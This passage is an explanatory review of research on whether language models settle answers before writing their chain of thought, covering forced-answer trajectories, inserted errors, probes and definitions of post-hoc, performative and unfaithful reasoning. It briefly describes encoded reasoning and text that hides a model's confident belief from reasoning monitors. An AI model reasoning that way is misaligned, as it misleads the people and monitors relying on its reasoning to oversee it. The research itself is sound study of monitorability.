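# Evidence that language models settle answers before writing their reasoning

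## What does it mean to settle an answer before reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it can reply at once, or it can write out intermediate steps and then answer. Researchers call the text between the question and the final answer a chain of thought, or written reasoning. Ordinary models write it when given an instruction such as "let's think step by step". Reasoning models write it by default because developers train them to produce long reasoning before they reply, usually by rewarding correct final answers. As *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out, a model generates its reasoning before its answer, but this order does not imply that the reasoning caused the answer.

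Whether a model settles its answer first matters because people read the reasoning to learn why the model gave that answer. Lanham and colleagues give medicine as a setting where trust in an output depends on knowing the reasons for it. Developers and safety researchers can also use automated monitors to check the reasoning for signs that a system intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as one imperfect layer of protection among several. If the model settled its answer before writing the reasoning, and the reasoning had no effect on it, both groups are examining text that did not produce the answer. A doctor could check every line of the reasoning given for a diagnosis, find no fault in it, and still not know why the model picked that disease.

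### How a model writes

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token. *Attention Is All You Need (2017)*, which introduced the transformer design used in nearly all current language models, describes how the model generates one token at a time and takes the tokens it has already generated as additional input for the next.

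In a forward pass, the network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The numbers computed in a forward pass are the model's activations, and most experiments that look inside a model examine the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model then typically samples from those probabilities or picks the most likely token, as *Universal Transformers* (2018) explains. Because of the sampling, the same question can lead to different reasoning on different runs, and sometimes to a different answer.

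The layers also move information between positions in the text, through parts called attention heads. Elhage and colleagues describe these heads as reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another. A mask stops each position from using information from later ones, so adding a word leaves the representations of the earlier words unchanged, as *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) notes. Software can therefore store what the network computed for the earlier tokens and reuse it at each new position. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) gives code for this procedure.

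When the model writes its answer, after perhaps thousands of tokens of reasoning, the activations from the question are still there, unchanged. The answer can draw on them directly and can also draw on the reasoning, but the architecture does not force it to do either.

A model can compute an answer before any reasoning only if the whole computation fits into one pass through its layers. Korbak and colleagues point out that information from a later layer can reach an earlier one only through a written token. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers, so it can run a computation through at most 96 layers in a row before some part of the result has to go into the text. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps than the layers allow, the model must use its text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues call this a necessity to think out loud, and they distinguish it from a propensity,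 where the model could manage without the text but tends to write it anyway.

### Two paths from question to answer

A question can affect a model's answer in two ways. It can affect the reasoning, which then affects the answer, or it can affect the answer directly, without going through the reasoning. The literature on mediation calls these the indirect and direct effects of the question.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, give the picture a formal shape. They write Z for the instruction, X for the reasoning and Y for the answer, and they say that X causes Y if changing X by hand, with Z held constant, changes Y on average. The quantity of interest is

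E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z),

where do(X) means that the experimenter sets the reasoning instead of leaving it to the model, and Y is scored, for instance, as right or wrong. A second test changes the instruction and holds the reasoning constant. The two tests can each come out positive or negative, which gives four possible structures:

| Structure | Does the reasoning affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect it directly? |
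|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No |
| Common cause | No | Yes |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | No | No |

Bao and colleagues treat the causal chain as the ideal. Under a common cause, the instruction produces both the text and the answer, and *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes the text as "more like an explanation to the models' hidden belief". Isolation also covers a model that answers from the question alone, whatever the wording, because Bao and colleagues keep the underlying question fixed and vary only the wording and examples around it. In the simpler two-path picture, this case belongs with the direct path.

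A causal diagram shows what determines the answer, but not when the model works it out. If the question determines the answer directly, the model may have worked out the answer before writing any reasoning and kept it, or it may have ignored the reasoning and worked out the answer from the question at the very end. Only in the first case did the model settle the answer early, but an experiment that edits the reasoning and finds no change in the answer is consistent with both.

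Reasoning can affect the answer through two channels, the words and the activations that the network computes while writing them. Later positions can use both. A model could in principle use the forward passes spent on its reasoning to do work that the words do not mention. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call this internalised reasoning. They also point out that training rewards a correct final answer but does not reward a model for making that answer depend on the text.

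### Four meanings of "settled"

Claims that a model had "already decided" can mean at least four different things about a given moment in the reasoning.

1. The answer is readable. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as its input, can predict the final answer.
2. The answer is available. The model would give it if someone stopped the reasoning at this point and demanded a reply, a procedure called forced answering.
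3. The answer is stable. The model would end up with it however the reasoning continued.
4. The answer is causally active. The internal state that encodes it helps to bring about the final answer, so that altering the state would alter the answer.

Two invented questions show how these can differ. The first is "What is the capital of Australia?" The second is "Take 17, multiply by 23, subtract 58, multiply by 4, add 219 and divide by 3", which has running results of 391, 333, 1,332, 1,551 and 517. Both examples concern the moment when the model has read the question but has not yet written any reasoning.

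A model that has learned the capital of Australia may well have retrieved "Canberra" by the end of the question. A probe could then read the answer, the model would give it if forced to reply immediately, and any reasoning it went on to write would reach the same answer. But the state that the probe reads need not cause the final answer. When the model answers, it could retrieve the capital again from the stored activations for "Australia" without using the earlier copy. In that case, deleting the earlier copy would not change the answer.

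Whether an answer is stable depends on which continuations are considered. A model might answer Canberra after any reasoning it would write itself, but switch to Sydney when an experimenter inserts a paragraph arguing for Sydney. Its original answer is then stable only across the model's own continuations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) separates the question of whether an answer forms before the reasoning from the question of whether later text can override it.

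The sum is different. Suppose its five steps are too many for one forward pass. If someone forces the model to answer before it writes anything, it must still give a number, say 500. The correct result, 517, is not available yet, and the activations do not contain it, so a probe cannot find it. But a model that is reliable at written arithmetic will reach 517 on nearly every run. The final answer is therefore stable but neither readable nor available, and it is settled only in the sense that the result of any calculation is settled before someone carries it out.

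An answer can also be readable by a probe without being available to the model, because what a probe can read depends on how fine a distinction it has to make. Suppose the correct answer is 517 and the activations carry only a rough sense of its size. A probe that has to choose between 12, 517, 9,000 and 40,000 will choose 517, but the model, which has to produce an exact number, will still reply 500.

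Once the model has written 1,332, only an addition and a division remain. The model may be able to do both in a single forward pass, so 517 could become available before it appears in the text. A probe should easily read 517 from the activations one token before the model writes it, but that wouldn't show that the model had settled on it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes any candidate answer, its activations must carry whatever is needed to produce that candidate. This is true even of a candidate that the model is about to mention and reject.

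Forced answering may also produce an answer that the model had not computed before it was interrupted. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Theater* that a few forward passes lie between the interruption and the reply, and that these can combine information from all the earlier text. Cox and colleagues consider calling an internal state a representation of an answer already chosen only if it both predicts the final answer and causally influences it. They concede that meeting both conditions is not sufficient, since pushing the activations hard enough could change answers by wrecking the model's ability to reason.

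### Post-hoc, performative and unfaithful reasoning

Three terms recur in this literature, and papers often use them as if they were interchangeable. They describe different things.

Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after something else has already determined its answer. Published definitions use different meanings of "settled". Lanham and colleagues define it as reasoning produced after the conclusion "has already been guaranteed", which is a claim about stability, but one of their tests cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer, which measures availability. For Cox and colleagues, the model has determined its answer before the reasoning starts. Liu and colleagues require that the reasoning was entirely unnecessary for reaching the answer. The choice of definition matters for a sum, because the result is all but guaranteed from the outset but the model still needs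 the working to reach it. It would be perverse to call that working post-hoc, and the definition from Liu and colleagues excludes it.

Performative reasoning is text that reads as deliberation at a point when the model's activations already favour one answer with high confidence. Boppana and colleagues informally define reasoning as performative when probes and forced answers can identify the model's final answer, but a monitor that reads only the text cannot yet detect that the model has one.

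Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning accurately describes what produced the answer. It is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires comparing the text with a process that nobody can observe directly. Lanham and colleagues call this a key limitation of their work, because without a separate way to understand the model's internal reasoning, they cannot know whether the text matches it.

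None of these properties implies another. Suppose a model retrieves "Canberra" at once and then writes, "I recall that the capital is Canberra. People often guess Sydney because it is larger." The text is post-hoc because it came after the answer. It is also faithful, because it correctly reports that the answer came from recall, and it makes no show of deliberation, because it names the answer in its first sentence. Lanham and colleagues write that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning which is not post-hoc may not be.

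Reasoning can also be unfaithful when the model did not settle its answer beforehand. Suppose a prompt mentions a professor's opinion. The opinion influences one step of the reasoning, and that step leads to the answer, but the text never mentions the professor. The model had no answer before it wrote the step, so the reasoning is neither post-hoc nor performative, but it is unfaithful to the extent that it leaves out part of what produced the answer. Liu and colleagues describe another possibility, encoded reasoning, in which the text carries information through a private scheme of word choice or punctuation. The model fails without the text, but a person who reads it in the ordinary way will not learn how the model got its answer.

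Performative reasoning need not be post-hoc either. A model might strongly favour Sydney while its text compares several cities, and then write down a fact about the seat of parliament that changes its answer to Canberra. The early text is performative because it hides the model's confidence in Sydney, but the reasoning is not post-hoc because that confidence did not determine the final answer. The text could even be faithful, if the fact about parliament produced the answer. Boppana and colleagues would disagree, since they describe performative reasoning as "unfaithful to the model's confident underlying belief". By their standard, faithful text must show how confident the model is as well as what caused its answer.

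Other papers use these terms differently. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts post-hoc reasoning as one of two kinds of unfaithfulness, so post-hoc reasoning is unfaithful by definition, whereas *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) suggests that the two may not be directly correlated. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses "performative" for a model that determines its answer early and then writes reasoning to resemble its training data, which is close to what Cox and colleagues call post-hoc. Its test compares the probability of the answer after part of the reasoning with the probability after all of it, which measures when the answer becomes available but not whether the text conceals anything.

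## What answer comes out when the reasoning is cut short?

Researchers use forced answering to find out whether an answer is available partway through a model's reasoning. An experimenter lets the model finish its reasoning, splits the text into steps (usually sentences) and deletes everything after the first. The experimenter then adds the marker with which that model ends its reasoning, if it has one, and the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", which the model has to complete. Repeating this with two steps, three steps and so on produces a series of answers called the answer trajectory, which runs from the model's answer with no reasoning to its answer after all of it.

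For the sum with running results of 391, 333, 1,332, 1,551 and 517, the trajectory might be 500, 540, 490, 517, 517, 517. The first three answers are guesses, and the right one appears after the third step, when only an addition and a division remain. Each forced answer comes from a separate run on a copy of the text, so no interruption affects the others.

### The first truncation test

Lanham and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question. The reasoning averaged about four sentences, which is very short by today's standards. They cut each piece off after one sentence, then after two, and so on, and each time asked the model for its most likely answer.

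They then plotted how often the truncated reasoning led to the same answer as the full reasoning, against the share of the reasoning they had kept. Their measure is the area above this curve. If the model gives its final answer from the start, the curve runs along the top of the graph and the area is 0. The longer the forced answers differ from the final one, the larger the area.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
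|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
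| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and when the model was forced to answer early, it seldom gave its final answer before the last two sentences of reasoning. On the three science sets where early answers matched the final one most often, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Lanham and colleagues take such frequent matches as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. When they inserted mistakes into the reasoning in a second test, the tasks ranked in almost the same order.

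Question difficulty explains part of this spread. A model that gets 96% of ARC Easy right without reasoning and 96% right with it must give the same correct answer both ways on at least 92% of the questions, so reasoning could have changed its answer on at most 8%. The small area is a true result about those questions, but it mostly reflects how easy they were for this model.

The gain in accuracy doesn't fully explain how much reasoning affects the model's answers. LogiQA has the second-largest area, but reasoning raised the model's score there by only one percentage point. On HellaSwag, reasoning changed a fair number of answers and lowered the score.

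### Do larger models rely less on their reasoning?

Lanham and colleagues suspected that a more capable model would rely less on its reasoning because it would more often know the answer already. To save compute, they compared only the answers given with no reasoning and with all of it, using a family of models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. On six, it did so more often than any other size.

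They also tried addition problems, setting the difficulty by how many numbers the model had to add. The answers with and without reasoning matched more often for larger models and, at any given model size, for easier sums. They concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning on a task.

How often two answers match is limited evidence for that conclusion. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three families of openly available models and at first found a similar pattern. In the Pythia family, the rate of matching answers fell as models grew to 1 billion parameters and then rose again. But the smallest models' answers matched simply because those models favoured particular letters, whatever the question.

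To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, asked each question again without reasoning, and counted how often the model picked the same letter as before. They then divided one rate by the other:

normalised score = (share of answers that stay the same when the model reasons) ÷ (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling).

Suppose a weak model always answers A. Neither reasoning nor shuffling the options changes its letter, so its score is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. Suppose a strong model chooses by content and keeps its answer 90% of the time when it reasons. Shuffling four options leaves its preferred option with the same letter only a quarter of the time, so its score is 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6. Without dividing by the shuffling rate, the weak model would score 1 and the strong model 0.9, so the weak model would look more post-hoc.

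With the correction, the high scores of the small Pythia models mostly disappeared. In the Llama 2 family, the largest models still scored highest. But the corrected score followed accuracy closely. R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, was 0.025 between accuracy and the original score and 0.74 between accuracy and the corrected score. Some of this correlation follows almost automatically from how the score is calculated, as on ARC Easy, because a model that is nearly always right both with and without reasoning nearly always gives the same answer both times.

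Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful reasoning, and they caution against using the measure to assess faithfulness. It is still true that, in the models from Lanham and colleagues and in Llama 2, larger models could more often give their final answer without writing anything first. This narrower result concerns which answers are available early, and it is roughly what one would expect of more capable models.

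### When the answer last changes

Reasoning models often write well over a thousand tokens, so a comparison of the two ends of the trajectory misses most of what happens. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence, mainly from the Qwen3 family of openly available reasoning models. They call the forced answers A₀, A₁, … Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning, and locate the last change at

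t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }.

t* is the last step whose forced answer differs from the next step's. If the answer never changes, t* is −1.

The trajectories turn out to be jumpy. A model may switch from C to B for one sentence and then return to C, and it seems wrong to count this as two changes of mind. Datta and colleagues call such an episode a transient flip if the model returns to its earlier answer after at most three steps. To remove these flips, they use a rule called hold-for-k, which accepts a new answer only once the model has given it k times in a row and until then keeps the old one. Here is the rule with k = 2, applied to an invented trajectory:

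| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| After hold-for-2 | – | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |

The raw series has three switches: C to B after step 1, B to C after step 2, and C to D after step 4. The last switch gives t* = 4. The brief change to B counts as one transient flip. The hold-for-2 rule ignores B because it never appears twice in a row. D first appears at step 5, and the rule accepts it when it appears again at step 6. The smoothed series therefore has only the switch to D, one step later than in the raw series. It has no entry at step 0 because the rule needs two answers to compare.

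Datta and colleagues tested four kinds of task: multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with a number as the answer, writing a search query, and choosing a software tool from a list. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, they report these results:

| Task | Answer never changes (raw / smoothed) | Tokens after the last switch (raw / smoothed) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 555 / 867 |
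| Numeric answer | 19.4% / 23.5% | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 148 / 107 |
| Tool selection | 97.7% / 98.8% | 647 / 856 |

They report that this model's answer changes in only 32% of queries and that an average of 760 tokens follow the last switch. Multiple-choice questions gave similar results across all the models they tested, with no switch on 50% to 68% of questions.

The 32% figure is an average over very different tasks. The answer hardly ever changes when the task is choosing a tool, but it changes in about four in five numeric problems. A different mix of tasks would give a different percentage, so 32% is not a general rate at which reasoning changes answers.

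The 760 tokens seem to come from the smoothed trajectories, where the plain average over the four tasks is 756. In the raw trajectories it is 549. Smoothing delays each switch it accepts, as in the example, but it can also remove a late flip, which makes the last switch much earlier. The averages also appear to exclude questions where the answer never changed. Including them would put nearly all the tool-selection tokens after the decision, but Datta and colleagues report a share of 41% in the raw data. The tool-selection figure of 856 tokens, which has a quarter of the weight in the average, therefore probably comes from about a dozen questions out of 1,000.

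The basic finding doesn't depend on these details, because even in the raw data a large part of the text comes after the forced answer last changes. To check whether that later text was needed, Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the activations when it was safe to stop. Using the probe cut about 500 tokens per query from Qwen3-4B and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on multiple-choice and numeric questions. But when they stopped the model almost at the beginning, accuracy fell by about 15 points on multiple-choice questions and about 60 on numeric ones, so for mathematics, at least, the model did not have most of its correct answers at the start.

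A model can keep the same answer throughout its reasoning even when it doesn't know the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Datta and colleagues found that the model's answer never changed in 39% of cases, although it got only 5.2% of the questions right. In at least about 34% of cases, then, the model gave a wrong answer at once and its reasoning did not correct it.

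### The commitment boundary

A switch of answer is a crude signal, because the model may give the same answer first with 30% confidence and then with 95%. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore followed the model's confidence. After each sentence they forced an answer and recorded a probability pᵢ for its first token. The improvement at step i is Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, and the commitment boundary i* is the step with the largest improvement:

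i* = argmax Δᵢ.

If confidence runs 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90, 0.92, 0.91, the improvements are 0.05, 0.05, 0.60, 0.02 and −0.01, and the boundary is the third sentence. Scalena and colleagues are inconsistent about which token this confidence refers to. Their main text uses the most likely token at that point, while their appendix uses the first token of the eventual answer. Under the main text's definition, the largest jump could mark a confident wrong guess that the model later drops.

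Across 3,119 pieces of reasoning from the OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence, which marks the boundary, was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest. This sharpness is stronger evidence than finding a boundary in each piece, because every series of numbers has a largest jump. Confidence mostly stayed near its starting or final level, and after the boundary it never fell below the halfway point.

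Across questions in mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, the position of the boundary depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the questions. In Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, the boundary often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens. In gpt-oss-20b, it came after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes gave other answers with high confidence and then dropped them.

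Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They picked a fixed percentage of the numbers at random and raised or lowered each by 1 to 5. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole text and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. Then they forced the model to answer and checked whether its answer matched the original.

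| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer survives when the text before the boundary is corrupted | Answer survives when the text after it is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more in this test, but the comparison favours that result. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted the earlier text, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no clean working to use. They left the whole clean derivation in place when they corrupted the later text, and a model could have used it to ignore or repair the errors.

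The 72% also doesn't fit well with the word "epiphenomenal". Bad numbers after the boundary changed the answer in the other 28% of runs, even though the untouched text before it was enough on its own to produce the original answer in every case included. So the later text has some effect on the answer, even if the effect is small when the text is sound.

Copying may explain part of this result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports adding a sentence with a wrong answer to the end of 60 pieces of reasoning that did not already end with a stated answer. The model gave that wrong answer in 62% of trials and never gave the right one. Models tend to restate their answer towards the end of their reasoning, so if the corruption in the AIME test hit a restated answer, the model may simply have repeated the altered number.

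Text can also seem unused because the same information appears elsewhere. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied a model that wrote out additions digit by digit. Stopping the model from attending to the passage where it used a carried digit disrupted the answer hardly more than blocking a random passage. When he also blocked the passage just before, where the model had worked out the carry, the disruption was clearly larger than for a random pair of passages. Dalton argues that a statement can be dispensable by itself and still belong to useful reasoning. If the text after a commitment boundary is useful, a test of one part at a time could therefore miss it, though his result doesn't show that such text is useful.

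### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Datta and colleagues find that in most cases the answer never changes. Scalena and colleagues find that a single sentence in the middle of the text typically takes the model from uncertainty to its answer. Both findings can be right because the two groups studied different questions.

Scalena and colleagues dropped every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. These filters remove any question whose answer never changes. If that answer is right, the model got it without reasoning, and if it is wrong, reasoning cannot have raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by that much. So the cases that dominate the results of Datta and colleagues are more or less absent from Scalena and colleagues' study.

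The first study therefore estimates how often reasoning changes the forced answer. The second looks at cases where reasoning helped and locates the point at which it did. On many ordinary questions, models can give their final answer at the start, so the boundary positions don't show that models generally decide a fifth of the way or halfway through.

The markers also differ, because a brief change of answer late in the text moves the last switch but not the largest jump in confidence. Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b at its medium reasoning setting. Datta and colleagues found that 36% of the tokens came after the last raw switch on multiple-choice questions and 25% on numeric ones. Scalena and colleagues found that 32% to 57% came after the boundary. These figures are not far apart, but they are only roughly comparable because the studies used different questions.

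### What forced answering cannot show

A forced answer may be one the model had not settled on before the interruption. Scalena and colleagues concede this about their own method. They call the added phrase a soft intervention because the model might have continued reasoning without it. Even if the forced answer matches the one the model would eventually have given, that doesn't show the model had already settled on it.

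An early forced answer can also match the final one by luck, or because the model reached the same answer in two different ways. With four options, a blind guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time. A model might also guess C from the wording of the options and later derive C by careful calculation. The forced answers would then be C throughout, just as if the first guess had determined the result. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change the text or the activations and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

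Reasoning can also change how strongly a model favours an answer without changing the answer itself. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports on a model that forecasts future events. When forced to answer without reasoning, the model gave the answer it usually gave when free to reason on 67% of test questions. Yet on about two-thirds of questions, reasoning concentrated more of the probability on the leading candidate. Confidence is part of a forecast, so the reasoning contributed something that a record of top answers alone would miss.

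The method can also make an answer seem to arrive later than it does, because it interrupts the model and imposes a format for the reply. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) compares forced answers with those the model reaches when it continues from the same point, and describes cases where continuing succeeds and forcing fails. In 59% of the failures, the model produced only one or two characters, typically a single number or symbol. In another 11%, it got the size of the answer right but made a slip such as a wrong sign or being off by one. The suggested cause is that a sudden demand for an answer looks unlike the text the model normally continues, and so triggers an immediate reply before the calculation is finished.

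If that is right, the interruption itself causes some of the flips and early wrong answers in a trajectory. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* also finds that the problem fades towards the end of the text, where a request for the answer naturally continues a nearly complete argument. Forced answers are therefore least reliable near the beginning, where claims of an early decision most depend on them.

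## Does the answer follow errors inserted into the reasoning?

Researchers can test whether the written reasoning produces the answer by inserting an error into it. For example, in the sum whose running results are 391, 333, 1,332, 1,551 and 517, they could change the second result to 363. Correct working from there gives 1,452, 1,671 and finally 557. If the model answers 557, the inserted error has affected its answer. If it still answers 517, the simplest explanation is that it did not use that part of the reasoning.

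Some experimenters cut the reasoning off after the inserted error and let the model write the rest. Others change one step and leave the later steps unchanged. In the sum, the second method leaves 1,332, 1,551 and 517 in place after the false 363, so a model could give the right answer just by reading the last line.

### The 2023 experiments

The early experiments used models now several generations old and matter today mainly because later studies borrowed their methods. Lanham and colleagues used the same assistant model and the same eight tasks as in their truncation test. A second model, without the assistant's training, rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and it produced a plausible one at least 80% of the time. The assistant then continued from that sentence and gave an answer.

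Their score is again an area over a curve, here roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the mistake could appear. It ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA, the algebra problems, and was higher than the truncation score on every task. Some of these changes may have happened by chance, because the assistant sampled new text after each mistake, and new text can end in a different answer regardless of the mistake, especially on hard questions like those in AQuA.

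Multiple-choice questions can also hide the effect of an inserted mistake. One AQuA question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say that in such cases the model often picks the closest option, but here the closest was 7.2%. If the model had picked that, its answer would have counted as unchanged even though it had followed the mistake in its calculation.

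Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of reasoning comes from something other than its stated content, such as a private code in the wording. They had a language model paraphrase the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, then had the assistant finish it. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all tasks. They paraphrased only the beginning because the answer nearly always appears in the last steps, so a paraphrase of the whole text would have given the assistant that answer.

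Extra tokens might instead help by giving the model more forward passes, whatever the tokens are. To test this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning sampled for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. This is good evidence that the model could not use the dots, but weaker evidence about whether it does hidden computation while writing real sentences, because, as they note, long runs of dots may be unlike anything in its training text.

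Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried to make a model depend more on its written reasoning. They had it break each question into subquestions instead of reasoning freely. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asked when each band formed. In one condition, it wrote and answered the subquestions in a single text. In another, it answered each subquestion separately, without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers. The researchers inserted mistakes as before, using 1,200 questions from four tasks and a model with the same base as Claude 1.3.

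| Form of reasoning | Answers changed by a mistake | Truncation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 9.6% | 10.8 | 86.0% |
| Subquestions in one text | 28.7% | 11.7 | 85.6% |
| Subquestions answered separately | 33.6% | 20.5 | 81.8% |

A higher truncation score means the model needed more of its text to reach its final answer. Answering subquestions separately raised both this score and the effect of inserted mistakes, but lowered accuracy by about four points. Putting the subquestions in a single text tripled the effect of mistakes but barely changed the truncation score. The model could still give its final answer about as early as before, but an error in the text was much more likely to change that answer.

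### An early answer can still be overridden

Cox and colleagues show the same split more directly. They tested five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four tasks with two possible answers each. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In one condition they replaced the model's reasoning with "...", and in the other they rewrote it with a mistake that implied the opposite answer.

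The dots flipped at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 pairs. Both exceptions were on a task about whether statements about sport are plausible, and the larger was 52%, for Gemma 2 9B. Misleading reasoning had a stronger effect, which varied by task. On Anachronisms, where the model has to say whether a statement about a historical event contains something from the wrong period, it flipped more than half of the answers for every model. Yet four of the five models gained at most about four points of accuracy from reasoning on that task. (The fifth, Qwen 2.5 7B, gained twelve.)

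So a model may not need any reasoning to reach its answer and may still drop that answer when someone supplies a bad argument, as in the invented case of Canberra and Sydney. A changed answer therefore shows that the altered reasoning could change the answer, but not that the original answer came from the original reasoning.

A flip rate of 20% could mean that the model had no answer of its own on as many as 40% of the questions, because half of all blind guesses between two options will match the earlier answer. The experiment supports the claim that answers are available early for most questions in most pairs, but not for nearly all of them.

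### Models repair errors

An answer can stay the same after an error is planted because the model corrects the error. In the sum, the model might write that 391 minus 58 is really 333 and continue from there, or it might silently replace the planted 363 by writing "333 × 4 = 1,332" on the next line. An experimenter who looks only at the final answer sees 517 in both cases and wrongly concludes that the model ignored the reasoning, when it actually relied on the corrected second result.

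Most users would also want the model to repair the error. Cox and colleagues describe a model that can already answer an easy question correctly but finds a mistake in its scratchpad. It can give the right answer or the wrong one that the scratchpad implies. Giving the right answer is arguably better, but an error test counts it as unfaithful.

Evidence that repair matters comes from Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, a method for training models to depend more on their reasoning. They replace a step with an irrelevant fact from a similar domain and let the model continue. Then they measure how much less likely the original answer a has become:

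s = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′),

where q is the question, r the original reasoning and r′ the altered version. A score of s means that the original answer is now eˢ times less likely. According to Swaroop and colleagues, when the score is below 0.5 the model has typically ignored the planted step or corrected itself.

Before any such training, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, which means a bad step made the answer about 1.8 times less likely. When Swaroop and colleagues instead deleted the step and everything after it, and did not let the model continue, the score was 3.47, or about 32 times less likely. The model clearly needed some written working, but it could recover from a bad step by writing good ones afterwards.

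Leaving the later steps in place prevents the model from writing a correction, but it also lets the model read steps that don't contain the inserted error. Before training, this version scored lower than letting the model continue in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. Neither version gives a neutral measure of how much one step matters.

LIFT roughly doubled the scores of both Qwen3 models on GSM8K with little loss of accuracy, but some of the gain may come from the models learning to recover from planted steps less often. Swaroop and colleagues left out training examples with scores below 0.5, which are typically the ones where the model ignored the planted step or recovered from it. They also made the Qwen models' sampling much more random after the planted step, partly to discourage recovery.

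### Edits that disturb the model

Altered text can change an answer simply because it is strange. The dots seem to have disrupted Gemma 2 9B in this way on the sports task, as well as removing its reasoning. They flipped its answers to 52% of the questions it had answered correctly with reasoning. But when Cox and colleagues asked the model for an answer with no reasoning, it got 77.8% of the sports questions right, so the lack of reasoning could explain a flip rate of at most about a quarter. The estimate is rough because there were only 50 questions, but the gap is large.

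*The Last Word Often Wins* reports an experiment that replaced the last line of worked arithmetic solutions with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then gave the answer with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 questions, which lowered its accuracy to 6%. Corrupting the last third of the solution raised accuracy to 16%. An experimenter who hadn't checked the effect of the replacement line might have concluded that errors help the model reason.

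### Copying the last stated answer

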